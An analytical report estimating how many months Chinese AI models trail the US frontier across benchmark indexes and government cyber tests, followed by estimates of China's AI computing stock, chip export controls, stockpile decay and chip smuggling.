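GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. On harder tasks that V4 Pro solves 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 61 percent of the time. On tasks that V4 Pro solves 90 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99 percent of the time, so the two look almost equal on an easy benchmark. CAISI gives each score a margin of 28 points, so the true ratio of GPT-5.5's odds of success to V4 Pro's probably lies between 11 and 18.

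Epoch AI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and how sharply scores rise with ability. It fits these together with the models' abilities, so a model can have a score without being tested on every benchmark. GPT-5 scores 150 on this scale.

### From scores to months

An index measures the gap in points. To convert it to months, an analyst needs the date when the US frontier had the same score as the Chinese model. There is rarely an exact match, because scores jump when new models are released. The analyst can count from the last US model that scored lower, which overstates the lag, or from the first that scored higher, which understates it. Or they can fit a smooth trend line for each country and measure the distance between the lines in months, which uses more of the data but can hide a sudden change.

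Using its index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025. The lag stayed between four and 14 months. Every model at the frontier during that time was American.

A small change in a model's score can greatly change its estimated lag. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, has a score of 146.5 in Epoch AI's data from May 2026. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April 2025, which makes the lag 7.5 months. With one more point, V3.2 would have scored above both o3 and xAI's Grok 4. The next model up was GPT-5, released in August, so the lag would have been 3.8 months. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for V3.2 is 143 to 152, so an average over several models is much more reliable than the estimate for any one of them.

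### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months or eight

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 and reported results about as good as those of GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were then about two months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the blogger yaroslavvb, used the Artificial Analysis index to estimate a lag of 2.2 months. CAISI rated V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

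Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. Both scored 96 percent on a university mathematics contest. But on PortBench, a private test CAISI built to measure how well models translate programs between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On the unpublished part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent.

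A developer can raise a model's score on a public test without making the model better at anything else. It may fail to remove the test questions from its training data, or train on thousands of exercises that closely resemble them. *How far behind are open models?* (Ihle et al., 2026) compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones on eight private benchmarks and nine public ones. It divided each benchmark into score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. The open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

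Private tests have faults too, and some of them exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret from Chinese companies, testers often run open-weight models through other hosting firms, whose software may degrade the answers without the testers noticing. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro on rented chips and checking that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published GPQA score. OpenAI has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private tests, and that access could raise its scores.

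CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, and its findings are politically useful. In NIST's September 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates". But CAISI settled on its benchmarks before it saw the results, and Ihle and colleagues, who have no such stake, found a similar lag using mostly different private tests. Eight months is therefore a better estimate of V4 Pro's lag than two.

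CAISI's estimate of V4 Pro's lag gives equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro was close to the frontier in mathematics and science and well behind in the other three, so giving most of the weight to science would have produced a shorter lag. The estimate also excludes price. V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest comparable US model, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs.

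### Kimi K3 and the claim that China has caught up

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model, and the chips behind it also caused controversy. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has claimed China has caught up. In *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, Shen (2026) reported that analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap to "weeks".

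Some of the evidence pointed to a short lag. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), reviewed the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for its K3 model. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5, also from Anthropic, on 12. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 ranked third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 trailed Fable 5, which was 37 days old, but had passed Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, so the lag was between 1.2 and 1.6 months.

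But 24 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks tested vision or agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). None tested cyber skills, and few tested mathematics. The Artificial Analysis index had a similar tilt at the time, with 58 percent of its weight on agents and short coding tasks. scaling01 therefore repeated the exercise on Epoch AI's scale. Epoch AI had not yet rated K3, so he estimated its score at 155.5 from the available results. That placed K3 between OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March, for a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. On FrontierMath, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

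CAISI did not publish an overall lag for K3, but it and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested the model's hacking ability. The ExploitBench benchmark measures how well a model can turn 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) scored K3 at 32 percent. The leading US models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the last stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the best US models reached it for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

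Among released models, China's had nearly caught up on the coding and agent tasks that most customers pay for, but not in research mathematics or hacking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on tests chosen at the research firm SemiAnalysis, but the firm still preferred Fable 5 for daily work.

### Cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute

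AISI is one of the few testers to have measured the same skill in the same way over several years. It uses two kinds of test. The first consists of 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for a technically minded beginner to problems for someone with ten years' experience. A model gets five attempts at each. The second consists of "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step without help. The best-known range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

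AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reported in July on V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched February's Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but got only as far as the previous November's Opus 4.5 on the cyber range. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

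The range results are weaker evidence because AISI has few ranges and cannot always tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro also came out before any open-weight model had matched the large jump US models made in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. K3 averaged 17 steps on the same range, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models, and completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts.

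### Models that US labs have not released

These estimates date a model from the day it became available. The lab has usually had it for longer. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, as they assume, 114 days passed before it released Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is a smaller model distilled from Mythos. Chinese labs have delays too, so what matters is the difference:

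lag between finished models = measured lag + US release delay − Chinese release delay

If a US lab waits 114 days to release a finished model and a Chinese lab waits 30, the lag measured by release dates is 84 days too short. Outsiders rarely know how long either lab waited. scaling01 guesses that the more thorough safety testing at US labs adds about a month.

An unreleased model far above the best Chinese one affects the forward-looking lag but not the backward-looking lag. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations. scaling01 estimates its score on Epoch AI's scale at 161, which is 5.5 points above K3. Moonshot's models had been improving by 13.8 points a year, so at that rate they would need almost five months to gain 5.5 points. Using fitted trend lines and counting from Mythos Preview's announcement, scaling01 forecast a forward-looking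 lag of 8.6 months for Moonshot, 8.8 for Z.ai and 11 for Chinese models as a group. All three are much longer than K3's backward-looking lag, because the US frontier had jumped in the meantime.

US policy also affected which models outsiders could compare. K3 appeared a month after the US government had Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models withdrawn, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). scaling01 suspected that labs were holding back their best work because they did not know what they would be allowed to release, and predicted that talk of catching up would stop once Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 were out. Both had been released by late October. On the new version of the Artificial Analysis index, the best models with published weights then scored 32, compared with 58 for the leader.

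### Kimi K3.1 Pro

By then Moonshot had announced a better model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It became available on 23 October 2026, and its weights followed on 4 November. Moonshot built it on the same base as K3 and gave it much more reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

Raschka measured K3.1 Pro's lag with the Progress Index, a second Artificial Analysis index designed to keep the same scale over time. The model scored 337, a level Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, 52 days before Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro to users and 64 days before anyone could download it. By the same method, K3 was 95 days behind at its release, twice the lag that scaling01 calculated from the older index.

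K3.1 Pro fares worse on the newest version of the Intelligence Index. In September, Artificial Analysis gave more weight to held-out tests, whose answers developers cannot see, "to prevent gaming". In October it raised their weight again, to 60 percent of the index. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, with 67 percent. But it scored 37 percent on a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects, against 68 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. On a new test of scientific research tasks, it scored 34 percent against 63 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

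Secrecy may not explain all of those extra 9 points. Artificial Analysis also replaced several older tests with harder ones and added more science, where K3.1 Pro is weak.

K3.1 Pro has done better in cyber tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, so the lag is about five months, and AISI concludes that the gap "has broadly held". Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data from the model before publishing the weights, so the company may be able to build a model that is better at hacking than the one AISI tested.

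Both results suggest scaling01's forecast was slightly too pessimistic about Moonshot. He rated Fable 5 almost level with Mythos Preview, and K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index about six and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The result could still be different on Epoch AI's scale, which he used for the forecast.

Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is harder to rank. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Alibaba claimed the model's performance rivalled that of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Raschka's comparison does not include Qwen4-Max because Alibaba did not publish the weights.

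### Open-weight lag as a substitute for Chinese lag

Many of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. In late 2026 the two comparisons give similar results because Chinese labs make the best open-weight models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, almost twice as far behind as K3.1 Pro.

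Open-weight models cannot stand in for Chinese models before mid-2024, because the best ones came from Meta. When Ihle and colleagues repeated their analysis with only Chinese models, the results hardly changed for the period after Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, but before that the Chinese lag was clearly longer than the open-weight lag. This helps to explain why Epoch AI reports an average lag of seven months for Chinese models since 2023 but only four for open-weight models since January 2026. The seven-month average includes the period when Chinese labs were furthest behind.

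The substitution can also make Chinese labs look worse than they are. It leaves out closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Max series, and it dates a model from when the company publishes the weights, even if customers have already been using it for weeks.

### The lag from 2022 to late 2026

The table gives the lag in months on three kinds of measure. The Epoch AI figures from December 2025 to April 2026 measure the lag from the first US model with a higher score, and the K3 figure is scaling01's estimate.

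| Date | Chinese model | Artificial Analysis indexes | Epoch AI's index | Government tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None measured | – | – | – |
| 2023 to 2025 | Best at each date | – | 7 on average (4 to 14) | – |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | 9.8 | – | – |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 4.3 | – | – |
| January to September 2025 | Open-weight models | – | – | 6 to 10 (cyber) |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | – | 7.5 | – |
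| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | – | 5.7 | – |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | – | 5.0 | – |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 | – | 8 (general) |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 | – | 4 to 7 (cyber) |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6, or 3.1 | 4.4 to 5.3 | – |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.1 | – | About 5 (cyber) |

The lag shrank between 2023 and January 2025. On that the evidence agrees, and R1 accounts for much of the fall.

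Since then, whether the lag has shrunk or grown depends on the measure. All three columns of the table suggest some narrowing in the first half of 2026. Ihle and colleagues, who studied a slightly earlier period, found that the lag was smallest when R1 appeared and had grown by spring 2026 on both public and private benchmarks. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, showed that a single index can mislead. When he extended the trend of the Artificial Analysis headline index, the open-weight lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. When he averaged the lag over the company's 18 separate benchmarks, it was almost flat at just under five months. On the projected date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

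Cloutier and colleagues argue that the lag grows and shrinks in cycles. A US lab finds a new approach, such as reasoning models in 2024 or reliable agents in late 2025, and pulls ahead until others work out how to copy it. On their tests, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the first reliable agent. They conclude that catching up takes half as long each time. The evidence for this pattern is weak, because it covers only three cycles and each was measured with a different set of tests. On some of the benchmarks that Ihle and colleagues used, R1 matched o1-preview after 4.3 months, about half the 8.5 months that Cloutier and colleagues measured.

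The lag seems to have had no steady trend since early 2025. It has mostly been four to eight months on broad or private tests, and one to four months on the public tests that developers watch most closely.

These measurements don't show how the export controls affected the lag. The first controls date from October 2022 and Epoch AI's series begins in 2023, so there is no measured lag from before the controls for comparison. The rules also kept changing, as did US labs' spending and how much Chinese labs learned from the outputs of US models.

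A lag in months can stay the same while the difference in ability grows. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the open-weight lag at 4.4 months, using data from the research group METR on the length of tasks that models can complete. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means they can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the doubling took three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long.

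## China's stock of computing power and its legal purchases

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI made these estimates in October 2026 from customs records and data on Chinese production.

That ratio of about seven to one is based on where the chips are, and China's share is smaller when they are counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle owned more than 70 percent. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the total. These figures imply a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which Chinese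 companies owned a little over 1 million.

The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's separate median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China. That is about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents in the country.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents from all the sources it could find, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Chinese-made chips account for about 904,000, legal imports for 460,000, smuggled chips for 452,000 and chips rented abroad for just over 1 million. Without the rented chips, the total is 1.8 million, close to Epoch AI's figure. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk took many of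 its sales figures from Epoch AI.

For ChinaTalk's second estimate, Nick Corvino instead worked out how much compute China would need to train and serve its models. He also got 2.8 million, without having seen the first number. He warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out, and with ranges this wide, the near-exact match is mostly luck.

China's total computing power at the end of 2025 was not much more than the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI alone was using. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the TPU chips it helps Google make, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is about as much as China had accumulated by the end of 2025.

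### How analysts count chips, and how far off they may be

Nvidia publishes revenue and rarely mentions how many chips it has sold. Analysts therefore divide revenue by an assumed price, then convert the chips into H100-equivalents by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. For the A800 in the first quarter of 2023, Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* has revenue of $351 million and a price of $12,000:

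chips = $351 million ÷ $12,000 = 29,250

H100-equivalents = 29,250 × (624 ÷ 1,979) ≈ 9,200

Nvidia did not report A800 sales separately, so even the revenue figure is partly a guess. Epoch AI inferred it from China's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales, which was about 19 percent at the time. Its estimate for that quarter ranges from 22,400 to 38,100 chips.

Errors in these models can be nearly as large as China's entire stock of computing power. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. Correcting this removed about 1 million H100-equivalents from the world total, nearly as much as all the compute Epoch attributed to Chinese owners.

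Data-centre surveys provide a check that does not depend on sales figures. Analysts use satellite images to estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, then work out how many chips that power could run. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power and 81,000 H100-equivalents of compute, or about 480 per megawatt. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which uses Nvidia Blackwell chips, has about 860 per megawatt. Anyone who estimated Horinger's compute from its power alone, assuming it held Blackwells, would overstate it by 80 percent.

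Surveys also miss some sites. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's survey to compare countries and treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound, because they cover only systems Epoch AI could verify.

Official Chinese figures are harder to interpret. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) reports 788 exaflops of 16-bit computing power in June 2025. An exaflop is 10^18 operations per second. An H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so the reported figure equals roughly 800,000 H100s. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a government speech that gave 1,590 exaflops for the end of the year. China may have doubled its compute in six months, but it is at least as likely that officials changed what they counted.

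Counts of cards can give a misleading picture of China's computing power. The market researcher IDC puts Nvidia's shipments to China at 2.2 million AI cards and AMD's at 160,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. ChinaTalk counts 1.9 million Nvidia chips and 35,500 AMD chips sold legally over more than four years. IDC's count probably includes many weaker cards.

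### Purchases before each ban

ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports, mostly from Epoch AI's data, show what Chinese customers bought while each chip was legal:

| Chip | Period of legal sale | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to autumn 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| AMD MI250X | Until autumn 2022 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Nvidia A800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
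| Nvidia H800 | Early 2023 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | From 2024 | 32,500 | 21,500 |

The A100 figure is the least certain because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide. Epoch AI says China probably took between 10 and 20 percent of sales.

The first rule was weak enough that Chinese companies could still buy A800s and H800s for about a year, which gave them their main opportunity to stockpile. Buyers had only days between the announcement of the October 2023 limits and the date they took effect for Nvidia's data-centre chips.

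In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 Nvidia A800s for delivery that year, for $1 billion, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. The October 2023 rule must have blocked much of the 2024 order, so the stockpile was large but well short of what the companies wanted.

There is less evidence that Chinese customers rushed to buy before the H20 ban. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the spring quarter of 2025, about 13 percent of its computing hardware sales. China's share of its revenue in 2024 was about the same. Because the ban stopped sales partway through the quarter, Chinese customers were probably buying somewhat faster than before. Nvidia sold no H20s in China the following quarter, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, though a customer elsewhere bought about $650 million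 worth.

Converting the H20s to H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed understates how useful they are. That measure equates 1.5 million H20s with 224,000 H100s, but they equal about 1.8 million H100s in memory speed, which often matters more for running models for users.

### What the leading Chinese companies hold

Epoch AI does not divide China's compute among companies, and the companies seldom disclose it, so these figures are rougher than the national ones.

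High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded DeepSeek, had a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the first controls. In early 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek also had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips: 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s. Their combined arithmetic speed equals that of about 24,500 H100s, though people often repeated the estimate as if all 50,000 chips were H100s.

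DeepSeek could have bought its H800s legally. But *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, argues that the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3 probably breached a separate US restriction on chips for supercomputers.

Omdia, a market research firm, estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, and that Meta bought 224,000 Hopper chips that year. If the Chinese orders were all H20s, ByteDance and Tencent each got the equivalent of about 34,000 H100s, less than a sixth of what Meta got.

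Alibaba also designs its own chips. ChinaTalk estimates that its chip unit has sold 470,000 of them, equal to about 70,000 H100s.

### Traces of chips in Tencent's code

In November 2024 Tencent released a language model, Hunyuan-Large, with its training code. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) tries to work out from the code which chips Tencent had used.

The code calls a communications library that works only with Nvidia chips, which ruled out AMD. It uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia has supported only since the A100 generation. It also lets chips in different servers read each other's memory directly, which ruled out gaming cards because Nvidia reserves that feature for data-centre products. The remaining short list included the A100, the H100 and the H20.

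Gupta and colleagues could not narrow the list any further from the code. They learned that Tencent had used H20s because the description published with the model names them. They identified the restricted chips from similar statements. Tencent's image generator HunyuanDiT came with a note that its experiments ran on A100s, and a paper from the team behind a Tencent video-game model mentions eight H100s.

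This is good evidence that Tencent's researchers used restricted chips, but weak evidence that Tencent broke the rules. The company could have bought its A100s before October 2022. Eight H100s fill one server, which the team could have rented legally. Gupta and colleagues note that the Hunyuan-Large code adjusts network settings that cloud customers can rarely change, so Tencent probably ran that model on its own machines. But those machines used H20s.

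*Whack-a-Chip* concludes that better software had made limits on hardware futile. It credits the H20 with three-quarters of the H100's performance, however, and for the arithmetic that dominates training the true figure is 15 percent. Tencent has described Hunyuan-Large as having 52 billion active parameters and 7 trillion training tokens, so the run took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP:

6 × 52 billion × 7 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^24

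An H20 performs at most 1.48 × 10^14 16-bit operations per second. At 30 percent of that rate, Tencent's run needed about 13.7 million chip-hours, or eight weeks on 10,000 H20s. With H100s, it would have needed about 2 million chip-hours. The control made the run take several times as many chip-hours, but Tencent could still do it because H20s were legal and plentiful.

### How many H200s China received

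The United States began considering licences to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China in January 2026, but almost none of the chips arrived for months. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" to mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

The first H200 deliveries came in August, after Beijing approved imports by ByteDance and Tencent. US licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 of the chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). At the end of the month, Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

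That forecast was wrong. The $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October would equal about 96,000 H200s at $25,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for an H100 in 2023. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips. That is consistent with the estimate of 96,000 if most of the ten buyers obtained about 10,000 each.

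According to the same story, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them in. At $25,000 each, they would cost $15 billion, more than six times what Nvidia earned from these sales. The mismatch may be because Nvidia had not yet booked most of the chips as revenue, or because the 600,000 figure is too high.

"Trivial" was a fair description in July, and it still is for Nvidia, which sells far more elsewhere. For China, 96,000 H200s are a substantial addition, equal to a fifth of all the foreign compute it had legally bought before. The 600,000 in Hong Kong, if they exist, would more than double its legal purchases. Beijing was keeping those chips out, so American controls did not cause the shortage they would relieve.

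### How a stockpile loses value

A chip bought in 2023 still runs as fast as it did when new, unless it has broken down. But it becomes less useful to a lab trying to match the frontier, because frontier training runs keep growing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts that growth at 4.2 times a year since 2018.

Suppose that a lab bought 10,000 H800s in early 2023, about 9 percent of those sold. At 30 percent of their peak speed, in 90 days they perform:

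10,000 × 3 × 10^14 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP

OpenAI had just released GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The lab could have matched that run with time to spare. If frontier runs grow 4.2-fold each year from there, the same chips fall behind quickly:

| Date | Frontier run (FLOP) | Share the H800s complete in 90 days | Time needed for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
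| March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 111% | 81 days |
| March 2024 | 8.8 × 10^25 | 26% | 11 months |
| March 2025 | 3.7 × 10^26 | 6% | 4 years |
| March 2026 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.5% | 16 years |
| December 2026 | 4.6 × 10^27 | 0.5% | 48 years |

The trend matches the largest training runs well up to 2025, and the later rows are extrapolations. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

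These figures may also understate what the H800s could do. The largest run does not always produce the best model. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, released in August 2025, is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a fifth of Grok 3's, and the 10,000 H800s could do 35 percent of that in 90 days. The compute in newly sold AI chips has also grown more slowly than 4.2-fold a year, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If frontier runs had grown only that fast since GPT-4, the H800s could complete 7 percent of one in March 2026.

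### Why controls act with a delay

After a ban on sales, a buyer can keep using the chips it already has. In the example, the lab could train at the frontier in 2023 whether or not BIS stopped further sales that October. The ban would begin to limit the lab when it needed a larger cluster and could not buy one.

Development time adds to the delay. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, 14 months after the last legal sale of the H800s it was trained on. The Institute for Progress, like most supporters of the controls, blames the late restriction of those chips.

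That explanation fits V3 and R1. However, if the old stockpile had been keeping the lag small, the lag should have grown during 2025 and 2026 as the stockpile became less useful, because Chinese companies could not legally import a chip that trained models as fast as the H800 between October 2023 and the H200 deliveries of August 2026. On most measures, the lag did not grow steadily.

Supporters can answer that the stockpile was only one source of compute. By ChinaTalk's count, five-sixths of the compute available to Chinese companies was smuggled, rented abroad or made in China. On that view, the delay will last until those sources run out or fall behind too. This is plausible, but it means the prediction no longer has a date.

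Another possible explanation is that Chinese labs did not need frontier-sized runs. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of GPT-4's compute. Ten thousand H800s could do that in 16 days. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking scores 145 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. As long as a small run can produce a model within months of the frontier, an old stockpile of chips is enough for the final training run, and the shortage limits experiments and service to customers.

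## Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad

Chinese companies get restricted American chips in two ways. Smugglers carry some into China, which breaks US law. Chinese companies also rent chips in data centres abroad, which was generally legal until November 2026. The US government has far more power over the rented chips because it can threaten to cut off an operator in Malaysia from further chips, while it can do little about a server already in Shenzhen.

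### How the smuggling works

In most of the alleged cases, a little-known company orders far more AI chips than it has any clear use for, as Grunewald (2026) explains in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* The company passes the servers to brokers, who send them to China through other countries. The brokers use front companies and doctored export papers, according to a source quoted in The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper by Grunewald and Fist (2025) for the Washington think tank CNAS, mentions shipments labelled as tea or toys.

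In the largest case, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro in March 2026. They allege that he and others sold servers worth $2.5 billion to a company that could not store or use them, and that brokers moved most of them to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total at about 80,000 chips. Grunewald names the reported buyer as OBON, a Bangkok firm. Running that many servers would take more than 100 megawatts, and Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred in total. In the indictment, prosecutors specifically allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. At the same average price, that is about 16,000 chips.

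Other cases are smaller. In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. Epoch AI counts about 10,000 chips in that case. A plea deal in the Hao Global case covers 1,776 chips believed to have reached China.

Sellers have had little reason to look closely at such buyers. Grunewald and Fist point out that an exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully, so companies tend to check no more than the law requires. When they wrote, BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia.

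### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

The documented volume of smuggling is tiny. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found Chinese government records of universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. C4ADS counted only chips named in the records, so the true volume is certainly higher. Every larger figure depends on extrapolation, unproven allegations or private data.

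Grunewald and Fist multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Journalists had found roughly 70 to 100 sellers in 2024 and interviewed some of them. Epoch AI, which reused the method, gives the ranges as 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. Taking a middle value from each range gives roughly:

75 sellers × 1,600 chips ≈ 120,000 chips

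That is close to the CNAS median of 140,000 for 2024. The sellers may have exaggerated their stock, and the ranges are so wide that the true number could be 10,000 or several hundred thousand.

Epoch AI combined this approach with a second one that starts from allegations of diversion. By the end of 2025, prosecutors and journalists had alleged that chips equal to about 282,000 H100s had been diverted or gone missing. Epoch AI reduced this to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up for smuggling that nobody had noticed. If chips equal to 130,000 H100s from the known cases arrived, for example, the total depends on the share of smuggling that comes to light:

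| Share detected | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 160,000 |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 10% | 1.3 million |

Epoch AI considers a detection rate of 25 percent the most likely, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud found rates of 25 and 33 percent. That is a weak basis for such an important number. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90 percent of the allegedly smuggled chips, so the estimate could fall sharply if either case proved unfounded.

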